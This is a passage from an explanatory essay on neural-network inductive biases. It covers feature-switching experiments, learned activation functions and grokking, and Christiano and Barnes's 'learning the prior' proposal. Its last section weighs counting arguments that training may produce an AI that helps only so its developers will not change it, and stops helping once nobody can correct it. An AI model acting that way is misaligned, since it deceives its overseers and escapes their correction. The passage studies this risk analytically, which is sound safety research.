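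The networks switched features at about the predicted amounts of data. Across many versions of the task, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976. The networks switched from colour to shape earlier when the colour was made less reliable, and they switched from shape to watermarks later when watermarks were added. They switched gradually, whereas the ideal compressor switches at a single point.

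These results support a general preference for short descriptions less strongly than the correlation suggests. The measure of simplicity is how quickly the same type of network learns the feature on its own, so it is unsurprising that networks use features that are simple in this sense. The theory makes a useful and non-obvious prediction of how much data it takes for one feature to displace another, but it does not explain why colour is easier than shape for networks to learn. The experiments also cover only one small architecture and features that the researchers could separate cleanly, which is rarely possible in real data.

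### Where a bias towards complex functions does better

If the usual bias suits only some data, other biases should do better on the rest. Teney and colleagues tested this by using a computer to design the activation function, which strongly influences a network's bias. They described the function by its values at about 50 points between −5 and 5, joined by straight lines, so it could be smooth, jagged or wavy.

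An inner loop trains a network with a fixed activation function. An outer loop measures the network's error on examples held out from training and adjusts the activation function to reduce that error. Each round starts from new random parameters and a new split of the data, so that the function does not become specialised to one network.

On image classification, the learned activation functions hardly improved on ReLU. When the search started from ReLU, it found a function very similar to GELU, which designers had already adopted through trial and error. Results differed on other tasks.

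| Task | Result with learned activation functions |
|---|---|
| Classifying images | Little or no improvement |
| Predicting the class number of the same images as a quantity | Clearly more accurate, with more complex functions |
| 16 collections of tabular data | Closed the gap between ReLU networks and decision trees |
| Images that join a digit and a photograph | Shifted the network towards either picture |
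| Addition modulo 27 | Reached high accuracy about ten times as fast |

Teney and colleagues measured complexity by how much a network's output goes up and down along straight lines between training examples. In the tables, a small change in a column such as the day of the week can change the answer abruptly. A decision tree represents such jumps easily, while a ReLU network tends to smooth them out. The best level of complexity varied from table to table, and some tables favored a simple function.

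The last task is to add two numbers and find the remainder after dividing by 27. ReLU networks often show grokking on such problems, meaning they fit the training examples early but predict new ones correctly only after much more training. The learned activation functions nearly eliminated the delay. Teney and colleagues take this as evidence that a mismatch between the data and the network's bias causes grokking.

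The learned activation functions had an advantage over plain ReLU because the outer loop had tuned them for each task. But functions tuned the same way for images gained almost nothing, so tuning alone does not explain the gains on other tasks. Complexity does not explain everything either, because on one set of images, networks with the same measured complexity but different activation functions had different accuracies.

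These results count against a general preference for smooth functions, but not against every preference for simple ones. "Add the numbers and take the remainder after dividing by 27" is a short description of a function that jumps constantly, and "Double the price on Saturdays" is a short description of one with a jump. TabPFN, which does well on tabular data, learned from tables generated by simple causal models, and its training tables included ones generated by decision trees. A learner should favour functions that have short descriptions in a language where the real patterns also have short descriptions.

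In the experiment with joined pictures, the outer loop needed examples in which only the photographs were informative to steer the network towards them. Someone therefore had to know already which feature was the right one. Even with this steering, the network came to rely mainly on the digits after enough training.

### Learning a prior that people would endorse

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2020 that people would not endorse a neural network's prior after thinking about it. The prior depends on accidents of the method, such as which solutions have a small norm or are easy for SGD to find. If new cases come from the same source as the training data, testing can reveal most of the resulting errors. The prior matters more on questions whose answers nobody can check. A network trained on human judgements might learn to give true answers or answers that people will believe,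 and the two fit the training data equally well wherever people judge correctly.

In *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, Beth Barnes explains Christiano's proposal with a hypothetical example. Every husky in a labelled set of photographs is standing on snow, but in a second, unlabelled set some are on grass. The rules "huskies are large, fluffy dogs that look like wolves" and "huskies are pictures with white pixels at the bottom" fit the labelled set equally well. A network may well learn the rule about pixels, though a person would find the other far more plausible. The people who label the images don't know all the breeds, so they cannot simply label the second set themselves.

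The proposal is to search for written background knowledge, z, that people find plausible and that helps them predict the known labels:

1. People judge how plausible various texts z are, and what label each photograph should have if z is true. One network learns to predict the judgements of plausibility, and another learns to predict the labels.
2. A computer searches for the z with the highest value of log P(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z). Here P(z) is the plausibility of z, and the sum runs over the labelled photographs x with their labels y.
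3. As the search reaches new kinds of text, people judge some of these too, and the two networks train on the new judgements.
4. People use the best z to label a random sample from the second set of photographs. A final network learns from these labels and labels the rest.

The formula is the logarithm of the product of prior and likelihood, so the search is for the hypothesis with the highest posterior weight under a human prior. People have already labelled examples such as huskies on grass, so the final network's own bias matters only for predicting further labels from the same source. Even then, a low average error does not rule out rare but serious failures, as Li and Teng's results on rare patterns also show.

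The data can outweigh the human prior. Suppose people find the description of the dog 1,000 times as plausible as the rule about white pixels, an advantage of about 10 bits. If the pixel rule predicts the training labels better by 0.002 bits per photograph, it overtakes the description after 5,000 photographs. A plausible z therefore wins only if it fits about as well as its rivals, or if people find the rivals extremely implausible.

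The main unsolved difficulty is how to represent z. Barnes points out that a text containing everything an image network knows would be extremely long, and that a search over texts has no gradient to follow. Much knowledge may also be impossible to put into words. People recognise breeds more easily from pictures than from descriptions, and it is much less clear how they could follow instructions about how proteins fold.

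Barnes also considers letting z be a neural network with written notes on its parts. This could hold more knowledge, but the notes might be wrong. A part that detects snow would work just as well on the labelled photographs if its note said "husky detector". To catch the error, people would have to notice that the part ignores ears, tails and fur, which requires a good understanding of the network.

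Even a readable z may be too long to judge. If it contains 1,000 independent claims, each 99% likely to be true, the probability that all are true is about 0.00004. Real claims are not independent, and judging them in small groups can miss how they fit together. Suppose we toss two fair coins and consider the claims "the first is heads", "the second is heads" and "they differ". Any two are true together with probability 1/4, but all three can never be true. If we replace "they differ" with "they match", every pair still has probability 1/4, and so do all three together. Judging pairs therefore cannot distinguish the contradictory set from the consistent one.

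Christiano has suggested that AI systems could help people use a long z, for example by debating a question and quoting only the relevant parts. This might help people label one photograph, which depends on a small part of z, but judging how plausible z is as a whole remains harder. Barnes calls the method more of a research proposal than an algorithm.

### Counting arguments about the goals of AI systems

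A similar dispute concerns AI systems that pursue goals. Suppose training rewards a system for helping people. A system that wants to help would do well, but so would one that has some other goal and helps only so that its developers won't change it. The second system might stop helping once nobody could correct it. The basic counting argument is that far more goals lead to this deception than to sincere help, so training will probably produce a deceptive system.

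This argument depends on the premise that training gives the different goals roughly equal probability. The same premise would imply that neural networks never generalise. Almost all labellings that fit 64 of the 128 kinds of mushroom are wrong about many of the other kinds, yet trained networks often predict the other kinds well, because their prior is extremely uneven. *How likely are malign priors over objectives aborted wip*, an unfinished forum essay, similarly argues that many behaviours minimise the training loss and only a few of them are good, but what follows from this depends on the prior.

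A better version of the counting argument for deceptive goals adds up the goals' weights instead of counting the goals. Showing that networks favour simple functions is not enough to dismiss this version. Even Mingard and colleagues' most chaotic networks favoured simple functions, yet almost every random draw was complex because there were so many complex functions. Deceptive goals could likewise have most of the weight even if each had very little.

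Suppose a goal's weight halves with each extra bit of description, and goals that would motivate deception have one-thousandth of the total weight. Suppose the reasoning needed for deception takes 20 more bits. Deceptive systems then have a total weight of about 2^−30. If sincere help takes 100 bits to describe, the odds are about 10^21 to 1 in favour of deception. But a system that has learned from human text may already represent what people want, so that sincere help takes only 25 more bits. The odds are then about 32 to 1 in favour of sincere help. If the same text also reduces the bits needed for deceptive reasoning from 20 to 10, the odds become about 32 to 1 in favour of deception.

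The case for expecting deception therefore depends on all deceptive goals together having more weight than sincere help, and on training being able to reach a deceptive solution. It fails if the network needs far fewer bits to represent sincere help, or if training finds sincere help much more easily. Nobody has measured any of the bit counts in this example.

The two sides also disagree about whether description lengths are the right measure. One critic objected in an online exchange that priors like Solomonoff's do not apply to deep learning, because it adjusts the parameters of a network with a fixed size and running time rather than searching over programs of different lengths. A defender of the argument replied that one can easily restrict such priors to algorithms of a fixed size.

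The reply addresses size, but not which algorithms are simple for a network. The parity function has a very short program, yet small networks with random weights rarely compute it, and gradient descent gets almost no signal for learning a hidden parity. A goal that takes few words to state could be just as hard for a network to acquire. Musat's theorem connects small parameters with short programs, but only for idealised networks, and it does not show that SGD finds the smallest parameters. The evidence so far gives little support to estimates based on program length alone.

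Shortcut learning is evidence that a network can perform very well in training without learning what its designers intended. This supports the worry that a system may learn the wrong goal. But a network that classifies birds by the water behind them is not pursuing a long-term goal or hiding anything, so the experiments do not show that deception is likely.

A language model's training data also shape its prior, which adds another uncertainty. In Deora and colleagues' experiments, whether transformers with the same architecture preferred simpler explanations depended on the tasks they had trained on. If a system first learns from human text, the weights of different goals may therefore depend more on that text than on the bias of an untrained network. This could favour either sincere help or deception, since human text contains many examples of both.
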